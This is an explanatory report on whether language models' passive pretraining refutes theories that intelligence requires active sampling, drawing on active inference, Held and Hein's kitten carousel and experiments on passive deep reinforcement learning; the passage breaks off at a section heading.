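# Passive pretraining and the claim that intelligence requires active sampling

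## The argument from language models, and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training, it works through an enormous collection of documents and predicts, piece by piece, how each one continues. It does not choose the documents. This challenges theories in which an intelligent system must choose what it observes, whether by moving about, probing things or running experiments. If a program can become capable by learning from text that others picked, those theories are either wrong or need rewording.

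These theories require what this report calls active sampling, in which a learner's outputs help determine which data it receives next, and the choice depends on the learner's current state. An infant who drops a spoon a second time to see whether it falls again is sampling actively. A passive learner's outputs have no effect on the data it trains on. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, 2024) gives a recent version of the argument that learners must be active. Living things have to control what their actions do to them, so they keep intervening on the world, and each intervention tests their best model of it. On this view, such testing is essential to genuine understanding, and generative AI, which learns only passive models, lacks it.

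### How pretraining works

Text reaches a language model as tokens. A token is a short stretch of text, often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then looks up which token really does come next in the document and charges the model a penalty, the loss. Over a passage of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ the loss is

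loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

where the sum runs over every position that has a next token, and the vertical bar means "given".

If the text is "The kettle is on the stove" and the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.25 after "The kettle is on the", the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, contributed to the loss, and changes them all slightly to make the true tokens more probable. It then repeats this with the next batch.

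Logarithms turn products into sums, so the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole passage. If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the model has given the run of three a probability of 0.1, and the three penalties (1.39, 0.69 and 0.22) add up to 2.30 nats, which is −ln 0.1. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be broken into next-token probabilities in this way, so a next-token predictor can in principle represent any such distribution. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) accepts this but warns that training will not necessarily find the right predictor even when the network could represent it, and constructs a simple task on which training fails to do so.

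The documents make up a fixed corpus, a body of training data settled before training begins, whose content does not depend on what the model does. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models called Metis-1.6, describes one with 804,755,808,835 tokens in 806 files and a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change. Both models trained on it in three phases. The first, 68.9% of the total, was broad web text, books, scientific articles and code. The second, 26.1%, leaned towards mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5.0% was a mix of curated technical prose, formal proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation. One of the two models went through 219,280 rounds of weight updates, and nothing it got right or wrong during them could change the data.

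### Why researchers call it passive

There are two places where a model's guesses might have fed back into its data, and standard pretraining closes both.

Within a passage, the model's predictions don't change the text it trains on. Suppose the model gave "table" a higher probability than "stove" after "The kettle is on the", but the document has "stove". The error changes the weights but not the text, so the context for the following token is still "The kettle is on the stove". Researchers call this teacher forcing. When somebody uses the finished model to write, by contrast, each token it produces becomes part of the context for its next prediction, so an early "table" would affect everything after it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* warns against confusing the two processes, and a good deal of loose talk about language models "acting" in training confuses them.

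A model's performance also doesn't affect which document it sees next. If it is bad at chemistry, it gets no extra chemistry, and if it has already mastered cookie notices, it keeps getting them.

Developers do choose the training data. They filter the web, weight some sources over others and, as with Metis-1.6, save the best prose for last. But they settle all this before the run begins, so the model's progress during training doesn't affect which data it gets. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) contrasts passive and active learning within a single experiment. Its training alternates three steps on the next-token loss given above with one step of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and then gets corrective feedback. The paper uses the next-token steps to stand in for a child's passive exposure to language, and the feedback steps for the child's active engagement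 with it.

Researchers who agree that language models' training is passive disagree about what follows from that. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, describe pretraining as the passive phase in which a language model does the vast majority of its learning, and they think passive training can achieve a surprising amount. *Active inference goes to school* takes the opposing view. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which organisms make their expectations come true partly by acting, and contrasts learning of that kind with the learning of current language models, which it also calls passive. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the same theory but find a smaller gap. They argue that language models fit the theory fairly well, except that the models lack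 a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. Kulveit and colleagues expected that the loop might soon close.

### Base models and deployed models

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. The products most people know have had considerable further training.

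Further work on a base model is called post-training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) sorts it into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen examples. Preference tuning trains it towards answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on its own attempts, which a program scores, for instance by running a unit test on code the model wrote. Developers then wrap the model in software that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. This code builds the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and runs the model through repeated cycles of reasoning, acting and observing. "Deployed model" here means the model after post-training, together with whatever tools it has.

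| Stage | What the model receives | Do its own outputs affect what it receives? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A fixed corpus | No |
| Imitation | Examples that people or other models produced | Usually not |
| Preference tuning | Judgements of rival answers | Often, where the answers are its own |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores on its own attempts | Yes |
| Use with tools | Search results, files, program output | Yes, though its weights usually stay put |

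A result from a deployed model is therefore weak evidence of what passive training did on its own. That has to be tested on the base model, and some developers make this easy. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more on science and reasoning, and then trained further to increase the text it can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000. The report calls the model at this point the base model. Imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning came afterwards. The developers released the weights from every major stage, so anyone can test what each one added.

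The middle step in that pipeline, called midtraining, complicates the argument. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 now train on hundreds of billions of tokens of material geared to the work of software agents before post-training starts. If developers assemble that material in advance, the model is still a passive learner in the sense defined above. But it has read a lot about how to act, and a "base model" of 2026 may be quite different from one of 2022. Researchers have also begun to try reinforcement learning during pretraining, the subject of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), and a model trained that way would not be a passive learner. The clearest evidence comes from models known to have had only next-token training, such as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla that Lampinen and colleagues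 tested without any fine-tuning.

### The argument

With those terms fixed, the argument is short.

1. Base models are capable.
2. They did no active sampling while acquiring that capability.
3. So capable cognition need not involve active sampling.

The argument from language models works by counterexample. One capable system that did not sample actively is enough to refute the claim that every capable system must have done so. The conclusion is modest, because active sampling could still be more efficient, produce better minds, or be necessary for some kinds of knowledge.

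The argument also doesn't depend on a much bolder thesis that used to accompany it, that next-token prediction could lead straight to superintelligence. A base model can fall far short of omniscience and still be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires active sampling. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) recounts the reasoning behind the bolder thesis. On this view, a model must learn some arithmetic to predict what follows "5 + 4 =", so a perfect predictor would have to learn everything, and one could type "The solution to alignment is:" and read off the answer. The post casts doubt on this reasoning, and that doubt may well be justified.

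Premise 2 is the safer of the two. It describes how a training program feeds data to a network, which is documented for any model whose developers have published their training method. Choosing a model that had no midtraining or early reinforcement learning avoids the worries about those stages.

Premise 1 depends on what "capable" means, and published definitions of intelligence differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. A base model on its own does poorly by that standard, because it has no goals until somebody writes a prompt that sets one. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of learning, memory and reasoning, a standard that a predictor could meet. The argument needs something like the second definition.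 A reader who insists on the first will think the argument is about knowledge rather than intelligence.

One can also deny premise 1 and say that base models only look capable. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) allows that next-token prediction mimics human language convincingly, but holds that without interactivity a program that manipulates symbols could not generalise beyond its training data. This makes the dispute partly empirical. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla four worked examples of a small experimental puzzle in which the hidden cause was always one of two features of an object. The model then solved cases where the cause was a third feature, provided that the examples included explanations or reasoning. This result is hard to explain as simple mimicry, though four well-chosen examples with explanations gave the model considerable help.

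The step from 2 to 3 also has a problem, because premise 2 is about how a model acquired its abilities, while the conclusion is about cognition in general. Someone who thinks a mind must sample the world while it is thinking, however it learned, can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. "Intelligence requires active sampling" covers at least five claims, about use, learning, origin, efficiency and discovery, and the argument is much stronger against some of them than others.

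Most critics, though, make one of two replies. The first is that active learners produced the corpus. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) observes that individual people wrote the documents to achieve particular goals in an outside world. On this view, people did the exploring and the model inherited the results. The second reply is that the strongest abilities came after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Critics who make the first reply can accept both premises and still deny that the model managed without active sampling, because it depended on sampling that people had done. If the second reply is right, premise 1 holds only for abilities that few people still find impressive.

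### What is at stake for AI safety

If understanding is possible without self-directed inquiry, a highly capable system that does not act for itself looks more feasible, and some safety researchers are counting on one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, fear that training a system on the consequences of its outputs gives it goals nobody specified. They propose a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset and whose deployed answers cannot generate further training signals. They do not consider passivity sufficient for safety, since a model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, and their design includes further measures against that. Passivity is still a large part of the plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already sketched that plan, comparing the proposed system's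 lack of goals to that of a pretrained language model. An objector in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* replies that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so a system forbidden to do it will fall behind its rivals and may never learn what causes what. Bengio and colleagues answer that humans or separate, auditable code can seek the information while the predictor stays as it is. This keeps the predictor passive, but it implies that some other part of the arrangement may have to seek information actively.

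## What counts as active sampling, and five claims about its necessity

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is passive on its own, but together with the people or code that seek information for it, it forms a system that chooses what to look at. So whether a system samples actively depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

The definition of active sampling contains two conditions, which are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let s be the learner's state, meaning whatever it has learned or come to believe so far, a its output and x the next piece of data. For an active sampler, a varies with s, and the probability of x varies with a. For a passive learner,

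P(x | a, past data) = P(x | past data)

whatever output a it produces. Some learners are neither passive nor active samplers, because their outputs affect their data without reflecting anything they have learned.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, use "passive" in nearly the same way, for training on data that somebody else selected and curated. Training can be passive even when the data keep changing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that continual learning, in which a system learns from a changing stream, doesn't require the system to gather the data itself. A model that developers retrain every night on the day's news is still trained passively, because it doesn't choose the data.

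### Five distinctions

A learner can choose its data while learning, while in use, or both. A doctor trained entirely through set lectures can still order a blood test, and a language model with fixed weights can still choose what to search for online. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, would count some activity during use as learning too, because they include adaptation to feedback within a single context. The argument from language models is about training, so "learning" here means changing the weights.

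Choosing outside data is also different from choosing what to compute next. Someone doing long division decides what to work out at each step and learns the answer without consulting anything beyond the page. Sampling is what Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, calls external exploration (the search for new data), as opposed to internal exploration (the search through possible explanations).

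When a tutor sets more fractions because a pupil keeps getting them wrong, the pupil's data depends on the pupil's state. That pupil is not a passive learner, but is not an active sampler either, because the tutor picks the exercises. A model in pretraining has even less influence, because its errors don't change what it sees next. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, object that models trained this way cannot choose what to read or ignore. They add that even a child who seems only to watch a teacher is learning in a social setting with goals of its own, which is a fair reason not to treat a classroom as the human version of a corpus.

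A choice can also be informed or random. Suppose a toy is under one of two cups and an infant has no idea which. Lifting a cup yields one bit of information. If the infant is 90% sure, lifting the cup yields 0.47 bits on average, and if the infant is certain, it yields nothing. An informed sampler takes into account how much it expects to learn, so its choices change as its beliefs do. Gopnik calls this directed exploration and reports that adults mix it with random exploration, in which they simply try things.

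Active sampling also differs from intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing what follows. A reader who picks the next book samples actively but changes nothing that the book describes. A randomised drug trial intervenes on every patient, but it assigns the drug at random so that the doctors' beliefs don't affect who gets it.

### Hard cases

A student who reads someone else's laboratory notebook from start to finish is a passive learner. The notebook may describe many interventions, and the student may learn from them what causes what, but nothing the student thinks affects what the next page contains. A student who gets confused on page 40 and turns back to page 12 is sampling actively, but only from what is already written. If the student wonders what twice the acid would have done and nobody tried it, rereading won't help. A model in pretraining is like the first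 student, because it reads the whole notebook in an order someone else set.

A robot that moves at random is not an active sampler, because it would have made the same movements whatever it had learned. It isn't passive either, since its movements determine what its camera records. It also intervenes in its surroundings. If it knocks over a cup, its data include the effect of hitting the cup. *Active inference goes to school* cites robotics research on motor babbling, the random flailing of infants' limbs, as evidence that even undirected activity helps to build skilled movement. The robot becomes an active sampler once its knowledge influences what it does. Many reinforcement learning programs are therefore active samplers even though they occasionally take a random action, because they usually take the action that looks best.

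The base model that reads its own output is the most difficult case. Each token it generates becomes part of its next input, and which token it generates depends on its state, so it seems to fit the definition. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. But the new token contains no news. The weights and the existing context fix a probability for every possible token, and a random number picks one. Write W for the state of the world, M for the weights and context together, and T for the new token. Then the information that T adds about W, for a system that already has M, is

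I(W; T | M) = 0.

The model is therefore choosing what to compute next, not sampling. It may still benefit, as someone doing long division benefits from writing down the remainder. Silver and Sutton similarly say that a model that adds tokens to its own context can in principle run any algorithm, but that this doesn't connect it to the outside world. If a search engine or a person answers what the model wrote, the exchange becomes active sampling during use.

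Attention in a language model is not active sampling, because it only weights tokens the model has already received. For each position, the network computes a weight αᵢ for every token it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the sum Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a list of numbers derived from token i. The weights depend on the network's state, so attention resembles choosing, but it can't bring in a new token. An eye movement is active sampling because it lets in light from a part of the scene that the eye wasn't pointing at.

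The New Savanna blog post *Intelligence requires agency* (2023) suggests that machine learning already involves agency on a very small scale, because the training program has to guess the next word and then modifies the model according to whether the guess was right. But the guess doesn't affect which word comes next, so this isn't active sampling either.

A series of successive models is harder to classify. People publish what a chatbot writes and carry out plans it suggests, and some of the results reach the web and then the next model's corpus. Writing in 2023, Kulveit and colleagues regard these effects as actions in a feedback loop that then took about a year. Each model is still a passive learner, because its developers fix its corpus before training. The series could count as a slow, weak active sampler if successive models are similar enough to count as one learner. That would not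 explain the abilities of the earliest capable models, which were trained before the web contained much chatbot text.

### Five claims

"Intelligence requires active sampling" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it | Would a capable base model refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A system shows intelligence only while it is choosing its inputs | A system that solves unfamiliar problems from one fixed input | Yes |
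| Learning | No system becomes capable without having chosen some of its own training data | A capable passive learner | Yes |
| Origin | Capability must trace back to active sampling by someone | A capable system whose data owed nothing to any active sampler | No, because people wrote its corpus |
| Efficiency | Choosing one's data is not strictly necessary but saves a large amount of it | Otherwise identical learners that need about as much data whether or not they choose it | No |
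| Discovery | Only active sampling yields knowledge that nobody has recorded | A passive learner that finds out something true and unrecorded | Only if it made such a discovery |

The use claim has few defenders. Even theorists who consider action central to the mind accept that some thinking happens without it. Pezzulo and colleagues write that brain circuits that evolved to control movement can detach from the loop of action and perception, and that the brain can then use them to plan or imagine a movement that never happens.

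The learning claim implies the origin claim, because if every capable system had to choose some of its own data, every capability would trace back to somebody's choices. The origin claim does not imply the learning claim, so a critic who gives up the learning claim because of base models can fall back on the origin claim. *Active inference goes to school* already includes this fallback, arguing that even if language models turned out to be real cognitive agents, their understanding would rest on the embodied experience of humans.

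The origin claim is hard to refute in practice. If someone trained a model only on years of weather station readings, a defender of the claim could reply that people chose where to put the stations, or that evolution shaped the people who designed the model. Pezzulo and colleagues include evolution among the timescales on which organisms actively engage with their surroundings. But if any past contact with an active being is enough, the origin claim is true of everything and we learn nothing about intelligence from it. Its defenders need to show that active sampling contributed something the model needed.

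Base models train on at least hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than any child hears. That fits the efficiency claim but is poor evidence for it, because children and language models differ in many ways besides who chooses the data. A good test needs learners that are otherwise alike, so psychologists have raised kittens in pairs, with one kitten controlling what both saw.

### What Mitchell, Silver and Sutton, and Gopnik assert

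The neuroscientist Mitchell (2023) comes closest to asserting the learning claim. *Free Agents* describes intelligence as acting well in unfamiliar situations, which requires knowing what causes what. A system may find that Y regularly follows X and still not know whether X causes Y. Night follows day, for example, but day doesn't cause night. The only way to be sure is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens, and a passive observer often never sees that case. Mitchell concludes that artificial general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data, but leaves open whether it requires a body. A program acting in a simulated world might be enough.

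The premises of this argument support only the weaker conclusion that somebody must prevent X, not that the learner must. The student with the notebook can read about what happened when someone else left out the acid, and the robot that moves at random will sometimes prevent X without choosing to. So Mitchell has a good argument that causal knowledge must usually trace back to interventions, which is close to the origin claim, but needs a separate reason why a report of somebody else's intervention isn't enough.

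Mitchell also suggests that animals may find general causal principles because they have to learn from little data, with little energy and time. If so, a learner with unlimited text could lack the pressure to find them. But this hypothesis concerns scarcity, and a passive learner can be short of data too.

Silver and Sutton concede much more to language models. They credit these models with "a sweeping level of generality" and say that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, mainly because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are by definition absent from existing human data, which is a version of the discovery claim.

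They illustrate this with models trained on the human thought of earlier periods. A model from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Moving from one way of thinking to the next took hypotheses and experiments, and a model without access to them would only repeat the ideas it was trained on. They propose an agent that learns over a long stream of its own actions, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam scores or the strength of a new material.

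Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with around 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof system. This is good evidence that self-generated data can take a system beyond its corpus. It doesn't show that self-generated data is the only way to do this, and AlphaProof did start with human proofs.

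*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) objects that agents of this kind would still depend on people to design their rewards, so the human work only moves from selecting data to selecting goals. This objection doesn't affect whether such an agent samples actively, because an agent can choose its own experiments while someone else decides what counts as success, as many employed scientists do.

Gopnik makes the most modest claim of the four, but her account of childhood is often relevant to the others. The account starts from a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A diner who returns to a reliable restaurant gets a good meal but learns nothing, while one who tries a new place may eat badly or find something better. Solutions tend to explore first and exploit later. Gopnik proposes that human life follows the same order, because adults feed and protect children, who are then free to try things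 that bring no reward.

In one experiment Gopnik describes, people chose which blocks to put on a machine, knowing that some would earn a reward and others would cause a loss. The blocks that caused a loss had a combination of two features, such as being both black and striped. After one loss, adults typically assumed that a single feature was to blame and avoided every block that had it, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschool children kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule. The adults were sampling actively, but their choices kept them from learning the rule. A passive learner who saw a shuffled selection of all the blocks would have seen the evidence they missed.

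In Gopnik's account, a long exploratory childhood helps mainly where the environment is varied and hard to predict, while chickens are competent almost from birth because much of the structure they need is already in place. Gopnik also stresses how much children learn from what other people tell them. This view is closer to the efficiency claim than to the learning claim, since Gopnik does not say that intelligence is impossible without exploration. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik goes a little further and suggests that childhood exploration may be the key to human innovation, which is a more cautious version of the discovery claim.

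### The argument from active inference

*Generating meaning*, which Pezzulo wrote with Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston, makes a form of the learning claim, but about "genuine understanding" rather than capability. It relies on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and can reduce an error in two ways. It can revise its model to fit the sensation, or it can act to make the sensation fit the prediction. A body temperature of about 37°C works like a standing prediction, and shivering or fetching a blanket helps make it true.

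Actions can also reduce uncertainty. Wen gives the quantity that an agent tries to make as small as possible when it selects a plan π, called expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P(o | C)]

Here Q is the agent's beliefs about the world's hidden state s, o is what it will observe, C is its preferences, and E is an average over the observations it expects. D measures how far an observation would shift its beliefs. For the infant with two cups and no idea where the toy is, lifting a cup produces an average shift of one bit, as calculated above. The other term rewards plans that lead to observations the agent prefers. Because both terms count, a hungry animal may look around before it eats.

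With that background, and with some details from the group's later papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A living thing has to keep its body within certain limits, so it must predict and control how its actions change what it senses.
2. This requires a model that includes its own actions and can separate their effects from events that would have happened anyway.
3. Acting keeps putting the model to the test, because a wrong model leads to results the organism did not predict.
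4. The results are good or bad for the organism, so what it learns includes what matters to it.
5. Genuine understanding rests on knowledge of this sort, and in humans language builds on it.
6. Generative AI learns passively, so it lacks this basis and does not genuinely understand.

The best reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who accept active inference but deny that it supports the conclusion. They take the theory to imply that a system with enough capacity can learn a rich model of the world just by reducing prediction error. Training on text is then a counterpart of perception. Since language reflects the world, a system that predicts text well has to model some of the world. They consider the passivity of language models mostly a matter of degree.

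This is a strong reply about knowledge. Active inference treats revising the model to fit the data as a real way of learning, so it cannot rule out in advance that a learner could learn a great deal that way alone. The reply is weaker against step 4, because a model in pretraining has nothing at stake that resembles hunger, and predicting text better does not change that. It is a separate question whether understanding a sentence about bridges requires having something at stake, and step 5 assumes that it does without giving an independent test.

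If "genuine understanding" means understanding that a system acquired through its own actions, no performance by a language model could count against the argument, and the argument would imply nothing about what such models can do. Pezzulo and colleagues took a more testable position in 2025. They allowed that agency might be unnecessary given large and diverse enough data, but warned that human data may impose a ceiling. They also said that a learner that can experiment will find new regularities and build more compact models. These are versions of the discovery and efficiency claims, and the existence of a capable base model doesn't refute either of them.

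There is also some evidence on where passive training on text falls short. *Conceptual blending in humans and language models* reports comparisons between people's concepts and those of language models without senses or bodies. The models recover much of the structure of concepts that have little to do with the senses or movement, but differ more from people on concepts that do. If all understanding depended on action, we would expect the differences to be more widespread. These models have neither seen a cup nor picked one up, so even the differences that do appear might be due to a lack of sensory input rather than an inability to choose actions.

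## Experiments that separate receiving data from choosing it

A yoked design is the cleanest way to test whether choosing one's data matters. One learner chooses what data to see, and a second receives the same data without choosing it. If the first learns more, the content of the data can't explain why. Comparing people who pick their own examples with people who get random ones is less informative, because the pickers may have seen better examples.

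Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, warn that yoking may put the second learner at a disadvantage that has little to do with the data. Having no control can be distracting, and only the first learner knows what is coming and can prepare for it.

### The kitten carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1963, in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They used ten pairs of kittens. Most pairs lived in the dark until one kitten was strong enough to pull the other. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum, at opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post. The active kitten walked about in a harness. The passive kitten rode in a small box that a linkage moved to match the active kitten's movements, so it saw much the same stripes without choosing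 where to go.

Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws before touching it, and moved an object towards its face to see whether it would blink. The third test used a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens stretched out their paws, blinked, and stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not stretch out their paws or blink, and they stepped down on the deep side about as often as on the shallow one.

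The passive kittens could see. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, but they hadn't learned to use sight to guide their movements. The dark-reared ones behaved normally after two days of running free in a lit room. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, note that the active and passive kittens may have had exactly the same visual experiences, and that the passive one may have lacked only a link from what it saw to how it should move.

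Other work with kittens confirms that visual acuity and visually guided movement can develop separately. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens* (2021), kittens kept in the dark for their first six weeks followed moving objects, and even struck at them, within a day of first seeing light, though their visual acuity took about three months to reach the normal level. Some visually guided movement therefore needs hardly any practice, and the carousel result shouldn't be generalized to all of it.

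### What the passive kittens were missing

The passive kittens may have failed because they had become timid or sluggish. Hein, Held and a colleague tested this in 1970 with kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while an apparatus carried them. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. A timid or sluggish kitten would have failed with both. In another experiment in the same series, kittens that had first been carried needed more hours of walking to acquire a simple paw response than kittens that had always walked, which suggested that being carried did some harm of its own.

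In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues questioned whether walking itself was necessary. They put some kittens in a stationary cart in front of toy cars racing round a track, and let others move their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group could walk around, but both responded properly to the visual cliff. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the kittens needed to pay attention to what they saw, but didn't need to walk. Froese and Ortiz-Garin reply that all these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so they could still explore a little.

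Eye movements seem to matter for learning to move by sight. Hein (1980), in *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, reports cutting the nerves that move one eye in dark-reared kittens and closing the other eye. The kittens could walk freely in the light, but for twelve weeks they bumped into obstacles and misplaced their paws. In week thirteen the nerves began to grow back and the eye began to move. A week later the kittens ran the obstacle course without a collision. Kittens that had learned to move by sight before the operation kept the skill afterwards, which is evidence against the use claim even in an animal that needs eye movements to learn the skill.

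Another problem is that the two kittens' data differed. Both kittens saw the same views, but the active kitten's views depended on its own movements, while the passive kitten could move its legs without affecting what it saw. Learning how a step forward changes the view requires data in which the view depends on the step, whoever chooses the step. The carousel therefore changed two things at once, control and the match between movement and sight. Froese and Ortiz-Garin find the same flaw in a later experiment that yoked pairs of mice in virtual reality.

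An experiment on touch compared people who controlled a movement with people who only received it. In each of 35 pairs, two blindfolded people held devices fixed to the same bar. One person slid the bar, so the other's hand made the same movement and felt the same vibrations, which signalled how close an object was. Both then judged which of two objects was wider, one 5 cm across and the other 8 cm. The study found no evidence that control helped. It's a weak test of whether intelligence requires active sampling, because some participants used strategies that didn't rely on spatial perception and nobody received feedback they could learn from.

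Experiments with adults in prism glasses have also had mixed results. Held's group found that people adapted to a distorted view if they walked around, but hardly at all if someone pushed them along the same route. In *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979) repeated part of one of these experiments, on whether lines look straight, and got negative results with two prism orientations. Other groups found adaptation in people who had been moved passively or had not moved at all. By the end of the 1970s, the usual view was that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

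### The same experiment with game-playing networks

A computer program can receive a full record of another learner's actions and their results, which removes the mismatch in the carousel. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modeled such an experiment on the kitten study. (They describe the passive kittens as lacking adequate visual acuity, which Held and Hein did not test.) They used pairs of neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The active network played an Atari game, and both networks trained on that play, in identical batches and in the same order. The passive network played only to have its score measured, and it never learned from those games.

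Each network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the player takes action a in situation s, with later rewards counting slightly less. It normally plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the network currently rates highest in s′, Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network, and γ is a number just below 1. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the network's own estimates form part of the target.

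The active networks learned to play, but across 57 Atari games the passive ones generally did not, except in easy games such as Pong. After 100 million steps of play, the active and passive networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

Suppose, for example, that going left at some junction is worth 10 points and going right is worth 4, and that the active network goes left 99 times in 100. The passive network correctly estimates left at 10 but happens to estimate right at 12, and its training data include too few right turns to do much to correct the error. When the passive network plays, it goes right and scores 4, but it doesn't train on that game, so it will go right again next time. A network that chose its own data would soon correct the error. If each update moved the estimate halfway to the observed score, one try would lower it to 8, and the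 network would go left from then on.

Occasional right turns in the data would eventually correct the mistake if the learner kept a separate entry for every situation and action. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its estimates, so the many updates for left can also shift the estimate for right and undo a rare correction. The mistake can also spread to earlier situations through bootstrapping. If the step before the junction earns nothing and γ is 0.99, its target becomes 11.88 when it should be 9.9.

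Choosing one's data doesn't automatically fix the opposite error. A network that undervalues an action avoids it, so unless it explores, it never sees the evidence that would raise its estimate. The adults in Gopnik's block experiment made this mistake.

### Starting from the same weights

Ostrovski and colleagues used a variant they call the forked tandem to rule out the possibility that small differences between the two networks' starting weights had grown and caused the result. They trained one network until it played well and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained only on that play. Although the two networks were identical when the copy was made, the copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

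The researchers considered three possible causes, which could also act together. Bootstrapping might magnify small errors. The data might contain too few of the less favoured actions. Or the network might generalise wrongly from common actions to rare ones. They changed one thing at a time to separate these causes.

| Change | Result for the passive network |
|---|---|
| Give it the targets that the active network calculated | Only slightly better |
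| In the forked version, train it on the rewards that really followed, with no bootstrapping | Play still collapses |
| Make the active network act at random more often | Much closer to the active network |
| Make the game sometimes ignore a chosen action and repeat the last one | No substantial change |
| Let it train on a larger store of past play | Falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
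| Update it more often on the same data | Worse |
| Share all layers with the active network except the last | About as good as the active network |
| Replace 10–20% of its data with its own play | Much closer to the active network |
| Replace half of its data with its own play | Gap disappears |

The first two rows show that bootstrapping made the problem worse but didn't cause it. The main cause was thin data on some actions, combined with a flexible network that generalized poorly to those actions. On simpler control tasks, the gap between active and passive learners was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones.

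We learn more about active sampling from the remedies than from the failure. The passive network improves when the active one acts at random more often, even though the passive network still chooses nothing. It therefore needs data on alternative actions, which another agent can supply. The passive network's own play is an especially efficient source of this data because it tends to try the actions it overvalues. A network that trains partly on its own play is no longer a passive learner, so the last two rows show the value of a little active sampling.

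Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from these results that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed body of data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one family of game-playing programs. A safer one is that training on a narrow record of someone else's play is a poor way to learn to play. Ostrovski and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research got strong results from fixed data in the same games, and suggest that this was because it used 200 million recorded steps, whereas they usually store one million. Lampinen and colleagues showed that passive agents can even learn how to experiment.

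### People who choose and people who watch

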